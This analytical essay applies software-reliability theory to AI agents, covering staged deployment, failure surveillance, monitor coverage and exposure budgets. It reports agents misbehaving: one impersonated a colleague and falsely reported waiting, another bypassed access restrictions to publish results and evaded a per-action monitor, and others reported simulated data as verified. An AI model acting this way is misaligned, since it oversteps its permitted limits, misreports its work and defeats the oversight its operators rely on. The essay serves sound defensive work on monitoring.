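A limit on the failure rate gives weaker protection as exposure grows. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo proposed in 2013 to start from a different belief, the probability that a system contains no fault capable of causing the harm in question. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of surviving n demands as

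S(n) = P + (1 − P)·(1 − q)^n

where P is the probability that the system is fault-free and q is its failure probability per demand if it is not. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not. If an assessor can justify P = 0.99, the chance that the system ever fails is at most 1%, whether it runs for a day or for 30 years.

This limit covers a whole fleet at once, because copies of one program are either all faulty or all fault-free. It also does not depend on how the hazard rate changes during a run. A fault-free system has a hazard rate of zero at every age, so the 1% limit holds even if a faulty version would deteriorate badly after hour 900.

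Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aviation certifies software. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs and 26 for the least critical ones it covers. The objectives concern development work rather than failure rates. Meeting more of them gives certifiers more reason to believe that no serious fault remains. The paper proposes to test this account, partly by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of flawed requirements, but it reports no answers.

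Some prior belief in fault-freeness also prevents a long clean record from lowering confidence in the system. This can happen when an assessor suspects that each success makes the next more likely, for instance because the tests are too easy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that, without some belief in fault-freeness, such an assessor should eventually lose confidence as clean tests accumulate, because the record increasingly fits the suspicion. With a 70% prior belief in fault-freeness and a 5% suspicion of this kind, worst-case confidence levels off at about 93%.

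### Whether a learned system can be fault-free

Engineers can realistically justify a P above zero for a small program whose inputs they can list. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider this generally implausible for the control functions of self-driving vehicles, which are complex and depend on machine learning. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* reaches the same conclusion.

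Agents built on language models are an additional difficulty because such a model usually picks each word at random according to calculated probabilities, and a harmful command may have a minute probability but never exactly zero. If that probability is at least some q > 0 for every action, the chance of avoiding the command over n actions is at most (1 − q)^n, which tends to zero as n grows, so the guaranteed floor P disappears. Developers can switch off the random choice so that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. But an agent that reads web pages and e-mails will keep receiving untested inputs, and it is fault-free only if none of them leads to harm.

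The weaker belief that a system is effectively fault-free may be easier to defend. Bishop and colleagues use this term for a system whose failure probability is so low that it adds almost nothing to the risk over the period of interest. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that an agent's rate of harmful failure is at most one in 10 million per hour. Over one assignment of 1,000 hours, the probability of a harmful failure is then at most about 5%, nearly all of it from the assessor's doubt. For 1,000 copies that run for a year, or 8.8 million hours in total, the limit rises to about 60%. The belief is therefore useful for limited exposure but does not provide a lifetime guarantee. The assessor would also have to justify the 95%, and there is no established record of similar agents running that long without harm.

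The original argument is more promising for the conventional software around a model. If an operator gives an agent read-only access to a database, the agent cannot delete the data through that route, whatever text the model produces, provided that the access control has no relevant fault. Engineers can examine the access control with ordinary methods. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini make a similar case for vehicles in mines and factories, where a simple subsystem could brake for any fixed obstacle. They do not extend it to public roads, because dangerous situations there are too varied for such a simple rule. An agent with access to e-mail, payments and a company's code can also cause harm in many different ways, and read-only access to the database limits only the risk to the database.

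### Using safe operation to justify the next stage

A prior belief about a system's safety may justify running it for the next month even if it can't justify running it for a lifetime. An aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, but perhaps only 1,000 test flights before certification. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass safely, the record supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

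Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate how large each step can be. They start from P, the prior probability that the system has no faults, and assume that if it has one, the failure rate is whichever gives the worst prediction. A very high rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a very low one is unlikely to cause one soon, so the worst rate lies in between. The worst-case prediction depends only on P and on the ratio of planned operation to past failure-free operation.

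| Planned operation, as a multiple of past operation | P needed for 90% confidence of no failure | P for 95% | P for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The developer with 10,000 clean hours could approve ten more assignments (another 10,000 hours) at 95% confidence if P is 82%. A P of about 30% would be enough for a single assignment. In the bottom row, almost all the confidence comes from the prior belief rather than past operation.

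A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run safely for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months. With P at 92%, this record supports another 600 vehicle-months at 95% confidence. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, it will use up the 600 in about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period covered never falls below 15.4 months, which leaves managers more time to react.

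The total risk over repeated stages can be lower than the risk of each stage suggests. Suppose an operator requires 90% confidence that each stage will pass without failure, and the probability P that the system is fault-free is 80%. Each stage can then be three times as long as all operation so far, and five stages take the total from 10,000 hours to more than 10 million. The chance of a failure anywhere in the sequence cannot exceed 20%, because a fault-free system gets through every stage. Five independent risks of 10% would combine to 41%.

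Staging means that fewer copies are running when the first failure occurs, but it does not make a faulty system safer. Having fewer copies running helps only if that failure is survivable and the operator then stops to investigate. Under this method, a single mishap leaves no confidence in future operation. The calculation also requires that neither the system nor its use changes between stages, and Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that vehicles with frequent software upgrades do not currently meet this condition.

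Adding copies at each stage is not enough for long-running agents. An operator who wants 1,000-hour assignments also has to lengthen the runs, perhaps from 10 hours to 30, then 100 and 300. Each extension runs the agents for longer than anyone has observed them, so the first runs at each new length should use few copies, on tasks where a failure would do little damage.

### Longer diversions for twin-engine aircraft

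Aviation regulators extended a time limit in this way for twin-engine airliners. From 1953, US rules generally required these aircraft to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began approving diversion times of up to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 for aircraft and engines with good enough records.

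The FAA's current certification rules tie the permitted diversion time to the rate at which engines shut down in flight, averaged over 12 months across the world fleet. The right-hand column below shows what these rates imply if the remaining engine fails independently and at a constant rate.

| Longest diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the remaining engine shuts down during the diversion |
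|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 18,000 |

Regulators required more reliable engines for longer diversions, so the risk in a single diversion did not rise. The 0.01 rate applies to every approval beyond 180 minutes, including 330 minutes.

Regulators could rely on experience when approving twin-engine airliners for routes far from an airport, because engine shutdowns are much more common than crashes. The rules normally require 250,000 engine-hours of service before approval. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, that much service would include about five shutdowns, nearly all of them survivable. The FAA also accepts extra design analysis and testing in place of the service record, and the Boeing 777 won approval to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport before its first passenger flight in 1995.

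The calculation fails if one mistake disables both engines. FAA rules therefore limit when airlines can do the same maintenance work on both engines in one visit. Operators of AI agents have no equivalent way to separate copies that run the same model.

### How quickly surveillance detects a change

Once a system is in service, monitoring can show whether its failure rate still matches the rate assumed when it was approved. Suppose 1,000 agents run continuously, each with a rate of 0.00001 harmful failures per hour. Together they run for 24,000 hours a day, so the operator should expect 0.24 failures a day, or about one every four days. If a model update raises the rate to 0.0001, the operator should expect 2.4 a day.

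An operator might raise the alarm on any day with two or more failures. At the original rate, this happens on only about 2.5% of days. But over a month of daily checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 53%, and over a year it is almost 100%.

Sequential tests allow continual checking. The operator keeps a score, starting at 1, that measures how much better the higher rate fits the record so far than the lower rate does. Each failure multiplies the score by 10, because a failure is ten times as likely at the higher rate. Each day of operation also multiplies it by exp(−2.16), or about 0.115, because time without failures favours the lower rate. Two failures on the first day would therefore raise the score to 11.5. If the true rate is the lower one, the score's average over all possible histories stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the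 operator checks.

After a quiet year, the score would be so close to zero that it would take a long time to reach the alarm level after a change. Engineers therefore often use a version called CUSUM, which returns the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This version will eventually give a false alarm, but with a daily update and an alarm level of 1,000, false alarms come at least 1,000 days apart on average.

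With these settings, the tenfold rise triggers the alarm after two to three days on average, when about six failures have occurred. If the rate only doubled, a score tuned to that change would need about ten weeks and more than 30 failures. A larger fleet allows a problem to be detected sooner, but only after about the same number of failures. With ten copies instead of 1,000, an operator would need seven or eight months to detect the tenfold rise.

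These delays apply only if the operator learns of each failure on the day it happens. If harm takes 30 days to discover, the fleet will have another 72 failures in that time at the higher rate. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent in the legal department of an aerospace company that had begun to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how the company would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, nobody could answer.

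Such agents can deteriorate without anyone editing them, for example when a supplier changes the model or a document source goes out of date. The paper proposes scheduled checks that the agent can still reach its sources, that its tools return the expected fields and that its answers to sample questions are still right. More frequent checks detect problems sooner but cost more and produce more noise. The paper's prototype gave the expected verdict in all six scenarios written for it, but this doesn't show how many real failures it would catch.

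### Warning signs of rare catastrophes

Counting failures is an acceptable way to learn about wrong invoices, but not about catastrophes. If each of the 1,000 agents failed catastrophically once per 100 million hours on average, the fleet would have a catastrophe about every 11 years. If that rate rose tenfold, the operator would learn of the change only from a catastrophe that surveillance was supposed to prevent, after an average wait of 14 months.

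For failures this rare, surveillance has to track more common events that tend to precede them. Bishop and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, which measure harm, such as accidents, from leading indicators, which are signs of how safe a system will be, such as near misses. Suppose agents' permissions block attempts at a destructive command 1,000 times as often as the agents cause a catastrophe. If these attempts rose tenfold, from 0.24 to 2.4 a day, the CUSUM test would detect the rise within days.

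A safety performance indicator is such a measurement tied to a specific claim in a system's safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough to operate. For instance, an operator may have approved an agent on the assumption that it attempts a forbidden deletion less than once in 100,000 hours. A higher measured rate shows that the assumption was wrong, even if every attempt failed. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls for developers to keep updating the safety case with feedback from operation.

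The link between warning signs and harm may change, however. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, studied 51 months of disengagements by Waymo's self-driving test cars. They found the trend useful for planning tests but warned against treating it as a measure of safety. As the cars improve, human drivers may trust them more and fail to take over when they should, which lowers the number of disengagements without improving safety. A company that wants a better figure may also find ways to reduce disengagements without reducing danger. Similarly, a fall in blocked commands may mean that an agent has become more careful, or that it has found a route its permission rules don't cover.

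Interventions also make the records harder to interpret. When a safety system stops an agent, nobody sees whether harm would have followed, so reviewers have to reconstruct what the agent would have done. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) points out that such reconstructions depend on the model used and may be inconclusive. It also shows that logs which record errors without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. For example, four errors in 50,000 decisions could be four unnecessary stops or four missed dangers.

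Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 72 will require providers to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written monitoring plan. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on its use, such as recruitment or the operation of critical infrastructure. Article 73 generally gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, with shorter limits for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. At 2.4 failures a day, a system would fail 36 more times in 15 days. The Act does not specify how large a rise in the failure rate a provider must be able to detect, or how soon.

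## Monitoring that can stop a run before harm

Surveillance across copies reveals a higher failure rate only after some copies have failed or nearly failed. A monitor watches a single run and can stop or correct it before harm occurs. The agent in the hypothetical case could have up to a 26% chance of harmful failure per assignment, and a good monitor could bring that upper bound below 1%. This calculation depends on conditions that are hard to verify.

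### What counts as stopping a failure

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up in the directory, then sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

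A monitor that read only these reports would have found nothing wrong. It would have needed access to the chat system itself, where the wrong name and the wrong recipient were visible. It would also have needed to act before the agent changed the name, because stopping the agent later would have ended the waiting but left the account renamed. A monitor must also be working when the failure develops, and it must not fail for the same reason as the agent. Both could fail together if they ran on a server that crashed or relied on a language model that misread the same instruction.

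A failure counts towards the monitor's coverage, c, only if every step succeeds. If a monitor detects 99% of failures, detects 95% of those early enough, and stops 98% of those detected in time, its coverage is about 92%.

### From coverage to a limit on harm

If harmful failures start to develop at a rate of λ per hour and the monitor stops each one with probability c, harm occurs at a rate of

λ(1 − c)

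per hour. The same multiplication works at every operating age, so a monitor with 99% coverage throughout a run cuts the cumulative hazard to a hundredth, whether the hazard rate is falling, constant or rising.

Testers can estimate a monitor's coverage by planting failures in test runs. If the monitor stops all of 300 planted failures, and these represent real ones, then by the zero-failure bound it misses less than 1% of failures, with 95% confidence. This lowers the upper bound on the agent's cumulative hazard over an assignment from 0.3 to 0.003, and the upper bound on the probability of harmful failure from 26% to about 0.3%.

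Without a monitor, the developer would need a million failure-free hours to support that limit, 100 times the 10,000 in the test record. Planting failures is much faster because testers don't have to wait for rare ones to happen on their own.

The calculation assumes that the monitor did not intervene during the original 10,000 hours. If it stopped two developing failures in that time, the clean record already includes the monitor's benefit, and multiplying by 1 − c would count that benefit twice. The developer should either disable the monitor's interventions in those tests or count each correct intervention as a failure of the agent. Counting two such failures would raise the limit for the agent alone from 26% to about 47%.

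A monitor can also break without anyone noticing, because a broken monitor and one with nothing to report are both silent. Suppose it breaks at a rate of λ_m per hour and somebody checks it every τ hours. The chance that it breaks between two checks is about λ_m τ, and on average it then stays broken for half the interval. The agent therefore runs unprotected for about

λ_m τ / 2

of the time. For a monitor that breaks at a rate of 0.0001 per hour and gets a check every 100 hours, this is 0.5%. Together with the 1% of failures that a working monitor might miss, 1.5% of failures could get through, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.45% per assignment.

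| Hours between checks of the monitor | Share of time unprotected | Limit on harmful failure per assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 1.8% |
| No monitor | 100% | 26% |

A proper test of a monitor is to plant a harmless failure and confirm that the monitor stops the run. A status message saying that the monitoring program is running doesn't show that it can still read the agent's logs or halt a run.

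The combined limit of 0.45% holds with only 90% confidence, although each test has 95%. The limits on the agent's failure rate and on missed failures each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. A developer who wants 95% confidence overall can require 97.5% from each test, which raises the combined limit to about 0.64%. Both combined limits assume that the monitor's own breakdown rate is known, but that has to be measured too.

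A monitor also cannot make up for tests that were too short. If the 10,000 hours came from ten-hour runs and the hazard rate rises with a Weibull shape of 2, the cumulative hazard over an assignment could be as high as 30. If 1.5% of failures get past the monitor, the chance of harm could still be 36%.

### Planted failures may be unlike real ones

The results from the 300 planted failures apply only to failures that resemble them. Testers plant the failures they can think of, and the monitor's designers probably thought of the same ones. If 5% of real harmful failures are of a kind that no tester planted, and the monitor misses all of these, the limit rises from 0.45% to about 1.9% per assignment, but the test results stay the same.

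Developers can reduce this problem by taking some of the planted failures from real incidents and asking people who did not design the monitor to invent others. They also need to hide part of the set from the designers. Once a team has adjusted a monitor until it catches a particular failure, catching it again is little evidence of how the monitor will handle new ones.

Coverage may also change as a run goes on, because many monitors for AI agents are language models that read the run's growing record. According to *Classifier context rot*, leading models miss dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when those actions follow a long record of harmless work.

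The effect of record length on a monitor's performance differs between models. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors on records of 2 to 64 turns. Average performance declined smoothly with length, but no single model followed that average. Two models were nearly perfect on short records and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-record results predicted the drop. A developer therefore has to measure the effect of length for each model used as a monitor, including any newer model that replaces it.

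If the missed share rose from 1% to 10% after the first few hours, the limit for the agent in the hypothetical case would be about 3% per assignment instead of 0.45%. A developer who planted all 300 failures early in the runs would not detect this rise. Spreading them evenly over ten age windows puts 30 in each, and a monitor that catches all 30 could still miss 9.5% of failures at that age. This uncertainty matters little if real failures are spread evenly too, because the developer can pool the windows. If the hazard rate rises steeply, most failures occur in the last windows, and the developer would need to plant far more than 30 failures in each of those.

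### Harm that leaves no time to intervene

To prevent harm, a monitor must stop the agent between the first visible sign of a failure and the harm itself. Suppose this interval is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 minutes. A monitor that takes L minutes to detect the sign and stop the agent is in time with probability exp(−L/30). If it takes five minutes, which is quick if a person has to read an alert and respond, it is in time for 85% of failures. To be in time for 99%, it would have to detect the sign and stop the agent within 18 seconds.

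Some actions cause harm at once, such as sending a payment or publishing a private document. A monitor that reads the log afterwards cannot prevent that harm. A monitor can instead hold each action until the check is complete, so its speed affects only how long the work takes. For an agent that performs 60 actions an hour, a five-second check on each adds five minutes of waiting for every hour of work. Operators can reduce the delay by holding only irreversible actions.

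Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, raise a stronger objection to monitoring. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, they prove that under their assumptions no policy of monitoring and intervention changes the probability of an irreversible event, and only prevention lowers it. They assume that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, so the result applies to monitors that act after the fact but not to a check that holds a payment until it is approved. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative. It does support removing the agent's ability to take an irreversible action when the work doesn't require it, since the operator then doesn't have to rely on a check that could fail.

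### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

A monitor that misses 1% of failures gives weaker protection as assignments accumulate. A 0.3% risk per assignment grows to about 26% over 100 assignments. A monitor with no faults would not have this problem, and a very simple monitor might have none.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed this argument from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim credibly that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Even if each system failed on one demand in 1,000, nobody could claim that both would fail on only one in a million, because separately built systems often fail on the same demand.

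For the simple system, Littlewood and Rushby therefore use the probability that it contains any fault that could make it fail when needed. They call such a system "possibly perfect". Whether its design contains a fault does not vary between emergencies, so the primary system is no more likely to fail in a particular emergency if the simple one is faulty. They then assume the worst, that a faulty simple system fails every time the primary system does. The probability that both fail is therefore at most the primary system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple system has a fault. With a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands and a 1% chance of a fault, this comes to one in 100,000.

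For a monitor on a system that runs continuously, Littlewood and Rushby derive the limit

rate of harm ≤ M + λP

where λ is the failure rate of the monitored system and P is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure. M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. If 2% of the agent's harmful failures came from a shared cause, M alone would add about 0.6% to the risk per assignment, twice as much as all the failures missed by a monitor with 99% coverage.

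A 1% chance that the monitor has a fault creates almost the same risk over a single assignment as a monitor that misses 1% of failures, but the risks differ greatly over many assignments. The figures below assume that the agent fails at the highest rate consistent with its test results, that the monitor never breaks down, and that the agent and monitor share nothing.

| Assignments | Chance of any harm if the monitor misses 1% of failures | Chance of any harm if the monitor has a 1% chance of being faulty |
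|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.95% |
| 100 | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1% |

Planted failures cannot justify the right-hand column, because a faulty monitor that misses one failure in 10,000 still has a 97% chance of stopping all 300 planted failures. The evidence has to come from analyzing the design. Engineers can prove mathematically that a small program follows a precisely stated rule, or use software that generates the monitor directly from the rule.

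*Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (Burns and Littlewood) applies the argument to control systems that must complete each calculation before a deadline. Engineers time the full-featured system by measuring it in tests, which may miss the longest possible calculation time. The simple system contains only the safety-critical calculations, and engineers compute an upper limit on their duration from the program and the hardware. If that limit fits within the deadline, the simple system never misses it unless the analysis is wrong, perhaps because the processor's manual contains an error. If the deadline is too long for stable flight, the aircraft will be in danger even when both systems meet it.

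Assessors' doubts about the two systems may also be connected. When the primary system fails a test, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood what safety requires and that the monitor's developers made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for shared mistakes and suggest one in 100,000 per demand as a cautious figure. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* because an assessor's beliefs about the two systems remain dependent on each other.

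Simple monitors can check some of what AI agents do. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes an agent that moves a robot arm around an obstacle. By the time the arm gets close, the instruction to avoid the obstacle is tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) back in the agent's context, and language models use such instructions less reliably as the context grows. The design stores the obstacle's position in separate software, which checks each route before the arm moves. The length of the run doesn't affect this check, as long as the stored position is still correct.

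In most work, an agent can do harm that no short rule describes, such as sending a customer advice that is polite and wrong. Suppose a rule can describe 80% of the agent's harmful failures, and the operator is 99% sure that the program enforcing it has no fault. With the other 20% uncovered, the limit on the risk of harmful failure per assignment is about 6%. If a language model also monitors the run and catches 90% of the failures outside the rule, the limit drops below 1%. An operator would do well to use both monitors, with the simpler, rule-based one guarding against the worst outcomes.

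### Choosing what to watch, and the cost of false alarms

A monitor can follow its rule and still fail to protect anyone if the rule is a poor sign of danger. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby recount that two computers controlled the movement of fuel between the tanks. Both had known faults, and the one the system rated healthier could not send its commands to the pumps.

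A separate device measured the fuel levels and produced a warning when they fell too low. Another computer ignored this warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this was probably to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. They suggest monitoring for an uneven distribution of fuel among the tanks instead, which could have raised the alarm early in the flight and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended that the low-fuel warning always get through.

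An unnecessary intervention can itself be dangerous. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, so when the aircraft really did roll that fast, the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the main instrument displays. Similarly, halting an AI agent halfway through moving a database could leave some records in the old system and some in the new. Operators need to decide in advance where an agent can stop safely, and let it reach that point unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

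False alarms also wear down the people who answer them. Suppose the monitor in the hypothetical case gives a false alarm every 100 hours. An assignment then produces about ten false alarms and at most 0.3 real ones, so no more than 3% of alarms are real. If operators dismiss a fifth of the real alarms along with the false ones, the monitor's effective coverage falls from 99% to 79% and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 6% per assignment. Operators may even disable a monitor that interrupts too often.

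Developers should therefore report a monitor's false-alarm rate together with its coverage, because changing the alarm threshold usually improves one at the expense of the other. Littlewood and Rushby combine the two by multiplying the rate of missed failures by the harm each one causes, doing the same for false alarms, and adding the results. A false alarm that only sends pilots to a checklist does little harm, but if the response can blank their instruments, the monitor must almost never trigger it wrongly.

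### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described the model whose failures the company's earlier tests had missed. The model could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The failures appeared while OpenAI employees were using it under supervision. Previous models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

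In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark and was told to post its results only to OpenAI's internal Slack. The benchmark's rules asked for a public submission. After trying for about an hour, the model bypassed the restrictions on outside access and submitted its results to the public site. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The leak did little damage, but OpenAI could not undo it. A half-hour test would have missed the behaviour.

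Another case exposed a weakness in monitors that check one action at a time. The model bypassed a safeguard through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, so the model followed them for longer. The new monitor reviews the whole run so far and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Since a false alarm only interrupts the run, the company could set the monitor to be cautious at first and reduce unnecessary pauses later.

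OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. An assessment of a monitor's coverage should rate such a miss by how severe it would have been if the command had worked.

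The replays provide only weak evidence about the monitor's coverage. OpenAI does not give the number of cases, but even if there were 20 and the monitor stopped them all, it could still miss up to 14% of similar failures. The company had also used these incidents to design its new tests and safeguards, so the replays show little about how the monitor handles new kinds of failure. The model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in each replay, because its choices are partly random and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. A replay in which the model behaves well does not test whether the monitor would have stopped the earlier behaviour.

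OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It did not report how many hours the model ran then, so outsiders cannot use this record to bound the failure rate. The case is better evidence for having a monitor that can pause a run, because the company found these failures by supervising a limited deployment and intervened before more people had access.

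### Where errors began in 95 failed runs

A monitor can only stop a failure early if signs of it appear early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues at Villanova University looked for such signs in 95 failed runs of six systems of cooperating AI agents. The tasks were mostly questions that required research, with some programming. For each run, an annotator identified the earliest error that led to the failure, any evidence that contradicted it, and anything the agents did in response.

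The errors usually began early. In the larger of two collections, which supplied 88 of the 95 runs, the median starting point was 18% of the way through the run, and the error typically became visible as a failure after another 67% of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those 68 runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported them as verified.

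These results suggest that a monitor would often have had enough time and evidence to catch the error. The annotator judged that an independent reviewer that read the ignored evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, and that checking the agents' beliefs against the outside world could have caught it in 43%. The researchers did not rerun the agents with either safeguard, so these percentages are estimates rather than measurements of coverage.

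The annotator was an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, and the study reports no comparison with human annotators for the same questions. The larger collection allowed one indirect check, because people had already marked the step that decided each failure. The step where Claude judged the error to have begun was within one step of theirs in 59% of runs. The two need not match exactly, since an error can begin before the decisive step, and Claude did place the start earlier in 37 of the 88 runs. It placed the start later in 11 runs, which is harder to reconcile with the human labels.

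The sample also contains only failed runs, so the study cannot show how often agents catch and correct their own mistakes, or how often a reviewer would raise a false alarm in a run that was going well. Almost none of the runs touched a shared or outside system, and none caused harm there. Most runs were also short, with a median of 9 steps in one group and 33 in another, so the long gap between error and failure may not carry over to runs of 1,000 hours.

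Other research offers little help with longer runs. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on how to validate systems that act over many steps. Of these, 105 were mainly about evaluating behaviour, and only 14 were mainly about whether a system stays acceptable over time. One reviewer chose which papers to include, but a few doubtful choices would not explain so large a gap.

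Some failures began outside the agents. Wang and colleagues used a simple text search, instead of the AI annotator, to look for a particular crash in the records of 58 runs of one system. In 26 of the runs, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and shut down the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A monitor that watched only the agents' decisions would have missed this, because the fault was in the software that ran them.

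An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 of the 95 runs, and the agents tried some kind of correction in 34, but no correction fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. The annotator judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it. A monitor that pauses such a run prevents the harm only if someone corrects the fault before the agents resume.

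## Budgets for exposure and risk

Even a good monitor misses some failures, so an operator may also set an operational budget, which can take three forms. An exposure budget limits how long the system runs or how many actions it takes, for example to 100 hours or 500 e-mails. A risk budget allows a fixed estimated probability of harm, and every hour or action uses up part of it. An error budget allows a set number of actual failures, after which the team stops changing the system.

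An exposure budget needs little more than a counter. A risk budget also needs a defensible upper limit on the risk per hour or per action, which is used to convert the allowed risk into a number of hours or actions. An error budget works only if somebody notices the failures. For any budget, the count must cover every copy of the system, work must stop when the limit is reached, and someone must have the authority to grant or refuse more.

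### What a 1% allowance covers

In the hypothetical case, 10,000 failure-free hours limit the agent's hazard rate to 0.0003 per hour, if the rate is constant. An operator who accepts a 1% chance of harmful failure can therefore allow

0.01 / 0.0003, or about 33 hours

of operation. This is the total for all copies together. A hundred copies would use it up in 20 minutes. If each of them kept its own clock and ran for 33 hours, the chance of at least one harmful failure could reach 63%, even with independent failures.

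To keep one total across all copies of an agent, the operator can make each copy draw time from a shared ledger, perhaps five minutes at a time, and stop when the ledger is empty or unreachable. The ledger has to include restarts, helper agents that the agent starts, and copies that other departments run. The agent must not be able to edit the ledger. Part of the allowance should stay in reserve so that each agent can reach a safe stopping point.

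A budget period without harm is a poor reason to renew the budget. Another 33 hours without harm extends the clean record from 10,000 hours to 10,033, which barely lowers the upper limit on the hazard rate. An operator who renewed after every such period would pass 1,000 hours at the thirtieth renewal, having accepted a total risk of 26%, 1% at a time. Whoever approves renewals should therefore see the running total, and should not be the person whose deadline depends on the renewal.

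Better evidence or better protection can justify a larger allowance. Another 10,000 hours without a failure would double the allowance to 67 hours. The monitor described earlier lowers the upper limit on failure risk to about 0.64% per assignment at 95% confidence, which would raise the allowance to about 1,560 hours, enough for one complete assignment.

### Adding up the risk of many copies

An operator can add the copies' failure probabilities without knowing whether the copies fail independently. For any two events,

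P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtracted term is never negative, so the chance that at least one copy fails is at most the sum of the separate chances. The same bound holds for any number of copies.

Dependence between copies does change how the harm occurs. In the table, 100 copies share the 33 hours, so each runs for 20 minutes and has a 0.01% chance of failing.

| How the 100 copies fail | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that ten or more fail |
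|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | practically zero |
| One-tenth of each copy's risk comes from a shared cause that makes all fail | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Always together | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The average number of failures is 0.01 in every row. Complete dependence makes the chance of any harm a hundred times smaller, but any harm that does occur involves 100 failures at once. An operator who could repair one corrupted database might not be able to repair 100 in the same afternoon. A budget for the chance of any harm therefore needs to be paired with a limit on how many copies run at once, or on how much damage they can do together.

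The sum is also valid only if each copy's probability applies to the conditions in which that copy will run, including the presence of the other copies. Tests of agents working alone don't measure what happens when agents can influence one another.

### 700 agents in one attack

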